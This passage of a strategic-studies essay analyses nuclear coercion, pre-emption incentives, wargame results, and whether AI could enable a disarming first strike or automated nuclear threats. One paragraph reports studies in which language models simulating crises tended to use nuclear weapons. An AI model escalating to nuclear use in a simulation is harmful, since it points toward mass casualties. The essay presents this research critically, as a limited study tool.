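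Schelling concluded that a state can benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or even from paying to improve its rival's warning system. A state that could disarm its rival would be reluctant to follow this advice, because it would give up some of the leverage it hoped to exploit. It would have good reason to do so only if it feared the rival's panic more than it valued that leverage.

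### When striking first beats waiting

Schelling's two players are equally able to surprise each other. A state that could be disarmed is in a worse position, because it can't hope to win by striking first, only to suffer somewhat less. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that absorbing the first strike would cost the threatened state 1,000, and that striking first would cost it 900, because its attack would destroy a few of the rival's weapons. If $q$ is the probability that the rival will attack, waiting has an expected cost of $1{,}000q$. Striking first is better only if

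$$1{,}000q > 900$$

so the state would have to think an attack more than 90% likely. If it thinks an attack is only 5% likely, its choices might look like this:

| Choice | Assumed result | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | All-out war, on slightly better terms | 900 |
| Use a few weapons | Even chance of ending the crisis at a cost of 100 or starting an all-out war that costs 1,000 | 550 |
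| Wait | 5% chance of attack | 50 |
| Disperse forces | Costs 2 and cuts the chance of attack to 2%, but adds a 1% chance of accidental war | 32 |
| Concede | Costs 10 and ends the danger | 10 |

Conceding is clearly best here, and a rival hoping for leverage would want the threatened state to reason this way. But the result depends on the last three words in the table. If the rival remained just as likely to attack after the concession, conceding would mean a loss of 60 (10 plus 50), which is worse than waiting. The concession would have to cut the chance of attack below 4% to be better than waiting, and below 2.2% to be better than dispersal.

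Further demands cause a similar problem. A rival that has won one concession by threatening to disarm a state still has the ability that made the threat work. If $f$ is the chance that each concession leads to another demand of the same size, giving in every time has an expected cost of

$$\frac{10}{1-f}$$

This is 20 if the chance is 50%, 50 if it is 80%, and 100 if it is 90%. Above 80%, the state would do better to refuse the first demand and accept the 5% risk. It would have even more reason to refuse if the rival demanded something that protected the state's arsenal, such as mobile launchers.

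Fear of further demands is therefore a good reason to refuse, but not to strike first, because refusing and waiting still means a far smaller loss than the 900 from an all-out attack. A rival that wants a concession should try to make its demand look limited and final, which is difficult if it boasts about what its weapons can do.

Other assumptions would change the threshold for attacking. If striking first would cut the threatened state's losses to 500, it should attack when it thinks an attack on itself is more than 50% likely. But a state in danger of being disarmed usually has too few weapons to reduce its losses that much by striking first. It might even lose less by waiting. If the rival meant to hit only remote missile silos, causing losses of 400, the state would never gain by starting an all-out war in which it would lose 900, unless it thought the rival's attack would lead to conquest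 or the fall of its government.

With the numbers in the table, limited nuclear use becomes better than waiting once the state thinks it is more than 55% likely to be attacked. The threshold for an all-out first strike is higher, so a desperate government might try limited use to shock its rival long before it would consider one.

A warning can also change the calculation within minutes. Suppose a state's sensors detect 95% of real attacks and have a 1% chance of a false alarm. In peacetime, when an attack is only 0.1% likely, an alarm should raise the estimate to about 9%, and the state should wait for more information. In a crisis, when an attack is already 10% likely, the same alarm should raise the estimate to about 91%, just above the threshold for striking first. Better sensors would reduce this danger, but a rival able to disarm a state might also be able to blind or deceive its sensors.

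### How a conventional war can threaten nuclear forces

Leaders might reach such a point even if nobody planned a nuclear attack. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intend nor want. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, distinguishes this inadvertent escalation from deliberate escalation, in which a state uses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy, and from accidents, in which nobody has chosen to use them. She quotes Posen's description of inadvertent escalation as "the unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war". Leaders in this situation choose to fire, but only because the fighting has put their nuclear forces at risk.

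In *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, her 2021 testimony to a congressional commission, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explained how American attacks in a conventional war over Taiwan could also threaten China's nuclear forces. China uses the same shore-based transmitters to communicate with its attack submarines and its missile submarines. If the United States destroyed the transmitters to win the naval battle, Chinese leaders would also lose contact with their nuclear-armed submarines. Sinking the attack submarines would remove the missile submarines' escorts. Strikes on radars and air defences would open corridors through which American aircraft could reach nuclear targets. Attacks on DF-26 launchers, even if aimed only at conventional missiles, would directly reduce China's regional nuclear force.

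These attacks would not necessarily alarm Beijing individually, but together they might look like the start of an effort to disarm China. American forces would also be trying to blind Chinese commanders, who might not know how much of their arsenal was left. Talmadge suggests that China might then destroy the air bases that most threatened its nuclear forces, or explode a weapon at sea as a warning. In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) had said that such limited escalation might be China's "least-bad response".

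In 2021, she considered the risk of Chinese nuclear use very low in absolute terms, and she noted that China would still have several brigades of intercontinental missiles far from the fighting. The idea that Beijing would use a few nuclear weapons to force an end to the war is her own deduction, and Chinese experts often say that China would not bargain this way. China's forces have also become harder to destroy since 2021, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). Strikes near the coast should therefore frighten Beijing somewhat less now than when she testified.

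A weaker nuclear state would have less room for error. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens pre-emptive use if a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". Schneider thinks a country like North Korea might be pushed into using its nuclear forces by only a little extra doubt about whether it could still command them. She also argues that a command system that depends on a few central hubs is more dangerous, because an attacker could disable it by hitting those hubs, so its owner would have more reason to fire early.

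### Whether damage limitation makes escalation more likely

An ability to limit damage could affect a threatened state in opposite ways. In the roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues, Glaser quotes his 2016 article with Fetter, in which they accepted that such an ability could in theory make American threats to retaliate against a limited Chinese nuclear attack more credible. China would then have less reason to expect that a few nuclear explosions would frighten Washington into stopping.

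The weapons a state would use to limit damage to itself in a nuclear war are mostly the same ones it would need for a disarming first strike. Talmadge, who cites Glaser and Fetter on these dangers, argues that if the United States pursues damage limitation, China could have a rational reason to abandon its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Fear of American weapons might still deter China from deliberately starting a war. But if a misunderstanding or a third country's actions drew the two countries into a war, the same fear would push Chinese leaders to escalate.

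The danger of an advantage therefore depends partly on how wars begin. Frightening the weaker side may keep the peace if governments start wars after cool calculation, but it adds to the danger if wars usually begin by mistake. Talmadge recalls that RAND analysts in the Cold War spoke of an "optimal amount of instability", enough to discourage an adversary from starting a crisis but not enough to make one run out of control. Powell's model gives some reason to doubt that a government could find this point, since in the model the danger first rises and then falls as defences improve.

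### Reasons to expect restraint

States have rarely attacked because they thought an enemy was about to attack them. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted three such pre-emptive wars among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders must often have feared an attack in that period, so fear alone is evidently not enough to make them strike first. But few of those leaders faced the loss of their main deterrent within an hour, and a count of wars leaves out pre-emptive attacks that nearly happened.

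The Soviet Union's conduct under the American nuclear monopoly also suggests that a vulnerable state can refuse demands without attacking. Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. It lifted the blockade the next year without going to war. Of the choices above, it mostly chose to wait and to make itself harder to coerce, by keeping a large army in Europe and hurrying to build its own bomb.

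This case is only partly comparable with that of a state whose nuclear arsenal could be destroyed in a first strike. The Soviet Union had no nuclear arsenal to lose, so it was under no pressure to use one quickly. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, too few to guarantee the defeat of a country that size. Stalin could also reasonably think that Washington was unlikely to attack without a major provocation.

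China's behaviour in 1969 is more relevant because it had a small arsenal. Talmadge reports that on three occasions Chinese leaders were convinced a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent, yet they did not fire. She still finds the episode worrying because China seems to have considered using its weapons even though it had to expect devastating retaliation.

Some experts think the danger of inadvertent escalation today is small. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu Riqiang examined three ways a conventional war might turn nuclear: China firing weapons it feared losing, an unauthorised or accidental launch, and an American attempt to limit damage. Wu judged the overall risk "extremely low". PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026), which draws on expert forecasts, also calls nuclear conflict between the two countries a low-probability outcome.

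Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), found that Chinese strategists were confident a war with the United States would not turn nuclear, partly because China could pressure Washington with space, cyber and conventional missile weapons instead. American experts worried more than the Chinese about inadvertent escalation but were also more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. If both sides kept these beliefs in a war, the United States might take risks with China's nuclear forces without either side seeing how close it was to a much larger exchange.

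### Wargames with a threatened command system

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). About 71% of the players were American, and over half had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16% considered themselves nuclear experts. Each team had four to six players and acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

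In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered pre-emptive nuclear use. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. The second learned that the neighbour had the same ability against them. Both conditions applied to the third group, and neither to the fourth.

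| Team had the cyber weapon | Team was vulnerable to one | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, which is at most about ten teams, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If nine teams used nuclear weapons and the cyber weapon made no difference, there would be only about a 0.2% chance that all nine came from the half of the teams that had it. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is probably not a coincidence.

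The threatened teams were more cautious than the theory of pre-emption predicts. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. Yet few teams in any group wanted to surrender the disputed region. The teams concentrated on conventional fighting and diplomacy instead of giving up the territory or striking first.

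Some teams also took steps that could cause an accident. One vulnerable team planned to give its forces "dead hand" orders to retaliate even if the leadership could no longer command them. Another team, which was vulnerable but also had the cyber weapon, told lower commanders to launch nuclear retaliation after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. Such an order might deter a cyberattack, but it could also lead to nuclear war if commanders mistook a computer failure for an attack.

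The teams with an advantage behaved more dangerously. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the cyber weapon but no vulnerability used it, as did 92% of the teams that had both the weapon and a vulnerability. Of 43 teams that described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on its command system, often with air strikes or special forces. Players trusted the weapon more than their instructions justified. Over 30% of the teams that had not received one included it in their plans.

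This is the best experimental evidence on how people react to a threat of this kind, but the threat was milder than that from a rival able to disarm them. The cyber weapon would block launches temporarily and would not destroy anything. A team that expected to lose its missiles permanently might have felt more pressure to fire. The teams also faced no live opponent, so they never had to respond to a rival who exploited their caution or kept making demands.

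A rival's general technical sophistication seems to matter less than a specific threat to a state's weapons. In early 2023, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying how far a rival had adopted artificial intelligence had no observable effect on the players' strategy. However, the games did not test how players respond to a rival that might be able to find all their submarines.

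### Games about limited nuclear use

Researchers have used other games to explore what might follow if a state used a few nuclear weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran two exercises set in the second month of a war over Taiwan. China was slightly ahead in the conventional fighting in one exercise and slightly behind in the other. The designers decided in advance that China would hit several American military targets with nuclear weapons at the end of the first turn. The teams then played freely for two or three more turns.

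CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) concludes that the two sides might keep exchanging small nuclear strikes without moving to general nuclear war. Players on the American side disagreed sharply about how to retaliate, and CNAS thinks such disagreement could lead a real government to compromise or give in. Limited nuclear use may therefore look more promising to a desperate state than it would if escalation were inevitable.

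The exercises' designers decided that China would fire first, so the exercises are not evidence that it would. They also concern a state trying to end a long war on good terms, rather than one about to lose its arsenal. An earlier CNAS study found that China would probably see little advantage in using nuclear weapons early in a war, while it still had plenty of conventional missiles. A threat to China's nuclear forces might prompt earlier use, since Beijing could not wait for its conventional stocks to run low if it expected to lose its nuclear weapons first.

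Researchers have recently begun to simulate such crises with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of people. In a King's College London study, the models tended to use nuclear weapons against each other in abstract scenarios. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, describes hundreds of more detailed simulations, including a war between the United States and China in 2030. In these, sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, not when their survival was at stake, and the nuclear use often stayed limited.

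Keay notes that human exercises gave similar results, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have repeated assumptions in the military doctrine, historical cases and wargame lessons that Keay supplied. Such simulations are useful for finding scenarios that planners have overlooked, but they show how particular models respond to particular instructions, not whether a frightened head of government would concede, wait or fire.

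## What each theory predicts about a perceived AI-enabled disarming edge

No state can be confident today of destroying all of a major rival's nuclear weapons before they are fired, but some writers think artificial intelligence could change that. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to stop a rival from retaliating: destroy its whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept what it fires back. They expect AI to help with each, but probably not enough to end mutual vulnerability. Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

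### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines at sea. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern missile submarines are so quiet that submarines sometimes collide. Winter-Levy says AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could help keep watch. Pimpale also suggests using satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather.

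Recent technical assessments are mostly sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that of the technologies discussed, only AI that processes passive sonar data can improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent. By contrast, Asia Times carried a forecast that by the 2030s the oceans may be as open to sensors as the skies became to radar. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that protecting submarines from new sensors may be impossible.

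A forecast that a technology is decades away depends on the pace of research. A paper on OpenAI's website considers a hypothetical in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that 20 years of expected progress would take two. But faster research would not make seawater easier to see through, so the physical limits are a better reason for doubt than a forecast of how long the research will take.

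The danger also differs between countries. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) thinks that hunting them would require enormous spending and that the result would be highly uncertain. China's noisier submarines would probably not survive a war or would have to stay in protected waters, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, so China relies mainly on its mobile missiles. China may still gain an edge at sea, however. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that it could easily end up ahead in fielding new undersea technology.

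AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. In most public models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area also reduces the number of warheads needed. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving the launchers faster. The Modern War Institute adds that AI could also help the defender hide its weapons, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

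### Blocking the reply

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network. It might delay retaliation while the attacker hunts for weapons. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and the networks have many backups. Even destroying a command network might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, since the test might look like the start of a war.

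Missile defence matters most in Pimpale's longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, because even a good first strike would probably miss some weapons. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. Firing four at each incoming warhead would give it about a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it would run out after 11 warheads. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which the country could afford if AI did most of the design work and paperwork that make military hardware expensive.

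Pimpale illustrates this with a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile. If the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack, but the article forecasts savings of about tenfold. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys or use weapons that interceptors can't reach, such as Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo.

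Even a highly reliable first strike could leave enough weapons for devastating retaliation. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, about three would survive on average, and if the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have only a 5% chance of destroying them all. The existing American interceptors might well stop three single warheads, but they could not stop the full load of a surviving submarine, which can carry as many as 200. A president would also have to order the attack without having rehearsed it against the real targets.

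### What each side believes

These writers mostly discuss whether AI could disarm a state and say less about who would back down in a dispute. That answer has to come from the theories, and it depends on what each government believes about the technology, whether or not it works.

Suppose a state with a lead in AI confronts a nuclear-armed target. Each would gain 5 by prevailing, lose 10 by submitting and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, so each would normally run a risk of up to 1.5%. The target's own limit stays at 1.5% in all four situations:

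| Situation | Risk the leading state would run | Risk the target expects it to run | Likely response of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts the target's surviving warheads from 600 to 450 | 2% or 1.5%, depending on the theory | The same | Yields a little sooner, or no change |
| Both believe AI can prevent 99% of the damage | 100% | 100% | Concedes something limited, or rushes to protect its forces |
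| Only the leading state believes this | 100% | 1.5% | Resists, expecting the leading state to back down |
| Only the target believes this | 1.5% | 100% | Concedes if asked, and rushes to protect its forces |

### A small reduction in expected retaliation

The two theories disagree most clearly here. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads, a rival's loss of a quarter of its warheads reduces the damage from war from 1,000 to 750, and the leading state's resolve rises to 2%. Kroenig would expect that state to win somewhat more often. If damage levels off at 300 warheads, it stays at 1,000 and the leading state's resolve doesn't change, as Jervis and Waltz would expect.

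Against an arsenal as large as Russia's, the theories disagree even about much larger reductions. Winter-Levy gives the example of an attack that destroys 90% of Russia's weapons, leaving about 180 deployed strategic warheads. If damage is proportional, American resolve rises from 1.5% to 14%. On the levelling-off curve, it rises only to 2.5%.

The two theories' predictions differ less for China because its force is smaller. If AI reduced the number of Chinese warheads that could reach the United States from 50 to 40, American resolve would rise from about 9% to 11% even on the levelling-off curve. No president could measure risk that precisely, but it is much harder to argue that extra protection is worthless when the rival has few weapons that can get through.

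Partial protection can make a nuclear attack more likely, as in Powell's model of missile defence. An AI system that found half of a rival's launchers might therefore help the leading state win some disputes, as Kroenig predicts, but make the others more dangerous.

### An edge that both sides believe in

If both governments believe that AI can prevent 99% of the damage from retaliation, mutual vulnerability has ended. The leading state could then credibly threaten a deliberate attack, and both theories predict that its superiority would matter.

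The leading state would need to be extraordinarily confident, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, includes a formula for how much victory must be worth before a first strike makes sense:

$$V^* = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, $D$ is the damage if it fails, and $I$ is the loss from the attempt itself. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $I = 0$, victory must be worth at least 1,000 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, 111 at 90%, and about 10 at 99%. In a dispute worth 15 (5 to gain plus 10 to lose), the attacker would need to be more than 98.5% sure of success.

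Even a successful strike might kill millions of people and horrify the world. If the leading state valued that harm at 50 ($I = 50$), even a perfect strike would not be worth attempting over a dispute worth 15. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to reduce this harm by allowing much smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But the leading state can engage in brinkmanship without preferring war. If it would lose 60 in all from a war, it would still run a risk of up to 23%, far more than the target's 1.5%.

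Pimpale concludes that a state with such an edge would have "enormous leverage" because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. That is probably too broad. If the leading state demanded the end of the target's government, the target might lose nearly as much by submitting as by fighting, so its resolve would approach 100%. The edge should be most useful for demands that the target can survive, like the Soviet demand in 1969 that China resume border talks. Winter-Levy also points out that the United States lost to North Vietnam and the Taliban, neither of which had nuclear weapons, despite overwhelming technological superiority.

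### An edge that only the leading state believes in

The leading state may get its edge without the target noticing. The target can see new satellites and interceptors, but it can't easily see that the leading state has become much better at analysing intelligence it already collects. In that case the leading state's resolve rises, while the target still expects it to back down at 1.5%.

The target therefore has no reason to give way in advance. It resists, and the two states enter a crisis they would have avoided if both had known about the edge. If the target quits when the risk reaches the most it will accept, the leading state wins, but both have run a 1.5% risk of nuclear war over a concession the target might have made without that risk. If the target had more at stake, say a loss of 40 from submitting, the risk could reach 4.5%.

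The belief may also be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that new technologies often go through a "hype period", when people think they work better than they do. Players in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues overrated their cyber weapon. A government that overrated its AI system in the same way would run far more risk than its stakes justified.

The same article describes "trust gaps", in which a technology works better than its users believe. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. A president who didn't believe it would be no bolder than before, even if the report was correct.

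### An edge that only the target believes in

A target might also fear an ability that its rival doesn't have, or doesn't know it has. The leading state's resolve stays at 1.5%, because it still expects to lose its cities in a war. But the target expects a much bolder opponent, so it would probably give in to a small demand.

The leading state may never make a threat, because it doesn't know it has leverage. If it learns of the target's fear, it can bluff, but it would have to back down if the target held firm.

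The threatened state's precautions could matter more than any bargain. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrent to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target their rivals' AI and chip industries before anyone has finished building the systems they fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that the less a state trusts its second-strike forces, the more likely it is to automate parts of its nuclear system in dangerous ways. The leading state, knowing of no reason for alarm, might interpret these moves as preparations for an attack.

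Reassurance would help, but a government can't easily prove that it is unable to find a rival's submarines. It can at least avoid raising the fear that it can find them. Lalwani recommends that officials choose their words carefully when they talk about racing to develop AI or being first to build a wonder weapon.

### Whether to conceal or reveal an edge

To get a concession without a crisis, the leading state needs the target to know about its edge, but telling the target may be self-defeating. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain that some weapons and sensors, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an opponent understands them. They call these clandestine capabilities.

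A state that keeps its ability to disarm an opponent secret gets no leverage from it. If it announces the ability without proof, the opponent may suspect a bluff, but proof would let the opponent fix the weakness. In the 1960s, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

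The leading state could try to prove its edge by telling the target where all five of the target's submarines were. If it could find each one only half the time, it would get all five right about 3% of the time, so a correct list would be very persuasive. But the submarines would move at once, and the target would start looking for whatever had given them away. The list would show that the submarines had been vulnerable that day, which is less threatening than proof that they will be vulnerable next month.

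Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability consider how easily they could replace it and how easily the opponent could counter it. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including nuclear ones. It kept the programme secret because Moscow could fairly easily fix the flaws. By contrast, it published intercepted Soviet radio messages in 1983 to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Sharing these was less risky because other countries could intercept such messages too, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist expensive changes. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), concludes that states are more likely to signal a capability when it could be duplicated and the rival may struggle to respond.

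By these tests, a state should hide an AI system that finds flaws in a rival's command network, because a rival that learned of it could repair the flaws. It should probably also hide software that recognises mobile launchers, because the rival could counter it with cheap nets and decoys. It could hardly hide thousands of orbiting interceptors, but the rival couldn't defeat them with a software patch. The parts of a disarming edge best suited to coercion are therefore the slow, visible ones, which also give the rival the most time to react.

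A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real but apparently fed it false details about the technology. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, favours this approach and adds that a weapon nobody can practise with may perform badly in war. The approach would be harder to use with a disarming edge, because a stealth bomber is frightening if it can probably get through, whereas a state threatening to disarm its rival has to convince it that almost nothing will survive. A rival that believed this would also have good reason to try every countermeasure it could think of, without waiting to learn how the threat worked.

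Pimpale's longer assessment considers both a secret and a public build-up. A secret one leaves the rival less time to respond, but it is useful only if the leading state attacks. A public one might make the rival capitulate without a fight. Pimpale thinks a state with better AI could improve its systems faster than the rival could counter them, and estimates that it would need two to five years to be able to disarm the rival. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more optimistic about the defender, partly because it can hide mobile missile launchers without equally advanced technology.

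### An edge that may not last

A sudden breakthrough might still provide leverage if the leading state revealed it during a dispute. If the target entered the dispute confident that its submarines were hidden, then learned that its rival could find them, it would face the kind of surprise threat that Downes and Glaser think works best. The historical support is thin, though, and a government would be especially suspicious of a claimed breakthrough announced just when its rival needed one.

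Making the threat could also destroy the edge. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But a state that receives a nuclear threat will probably disperse its forces. Suppose three of its warheads would survive a surprise attack, but 60 would survive an attack after dispersal. On the levelling-off curve, the attacker's resolve would fall from 100% before the threat to about 7% after dispersal. The attacker would still have an advantage over a target with a resolve of 1.5%, but it could no longer credibly threaten a deliberate attack.

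A temporary edge creates pressure to act quickly. If a strike now would cause the leading state 60 units of harm and a war after the target had repaired its forces would cause 1,000, then on those numbers alone the state should strike if it thinks a later war is more than 6% likely. Governments do not always reason this way. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack. The Modern War Institute expects any lead in finding hidden weapons to be brief and hard to assess at the time, and suggests that this uncertainty may discourage a first strike.

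The target, by contrast, has an incentive to delay. It can agree to talks, as China did in 1969, giving up little while gaining time to disperse or hide its weapons. The leading state would foresee this and might demand something that made its edge permanent, such as a ban on mobile launchers, but the target would have the most reason to refuse that kind of demand. A short-lived edge is therefore likely to lead to either minor concessions or a very dangerous confrontation.

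### Automated nuclear threats

AI might also affect coercion by taking launch decisions away from people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that, by most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Russia reportedly still has it. The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have proposed an American equivalent. North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

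Automatic retaliation would help a state whose weapons could survive an attack but whose leaders might not. If a rival could destroy the weapons themselves, the state would instead need a system that launched on warning, which is much more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction, but a fully automatic system might have launched.

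In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine a more aggressive use, in which a state automates a threat to use nuclear weapons first. The prospect of retaliation would not make a computer hesitate, so the threat might be easier to believe. They surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if the alliance intervened. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others read that a computer would order it automatically.

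Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. Among the politicians, it raised support for backing down by nine points, although they did not on average find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates and preferred to be safe. The result could also be chance. If about 50 politicians read each version and answered yes or no, random variation would often produce a gap of nine points. The public result is much less likely to be chance, but it measures what survey respondents believe about a threat, not how a government would respond to one.

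The survey also told respondents that the system existed. A real government would have to prove this to its enemy, and it would be very unlikely to share code that the enemy could search for weaknesses. If automation helped a state win disputes, governments would also have a reason to pretend they had automated their weapons while keeping control of them. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a moderate chance that the system is real might frighten an opponent, and that leaders would put their reputations at stake by making public statements.

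The larger objection is that the machine might launch by mistake. If it had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the risk over 30 years would be about 3%, twice what the states in the earlier example would accept to win a dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn of hacking, and advise NATO countries not to build such systems. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Kimball thinks this principle is not enough by itself, because governments have not agreed on what it requires and leaders under stress may trust a machine's output. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition in military AI could leave less time for decisions in a crisis, making it more tempting to delegate them to machines.

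If automated threats did work, they would weaken the case for superiority. Automation makes a threat more believable without reducing the damage a state would suffer, so a state with 300 warheads could use it as effectively as one with 3,000. But the machine would need a precise trigger, and an opponent could approach that trigger in small steps, as Western governments did when they armed Ukraine. If the trigger were sensitive enough to stop the first step, a shipment of missiles could start a nuclear war.
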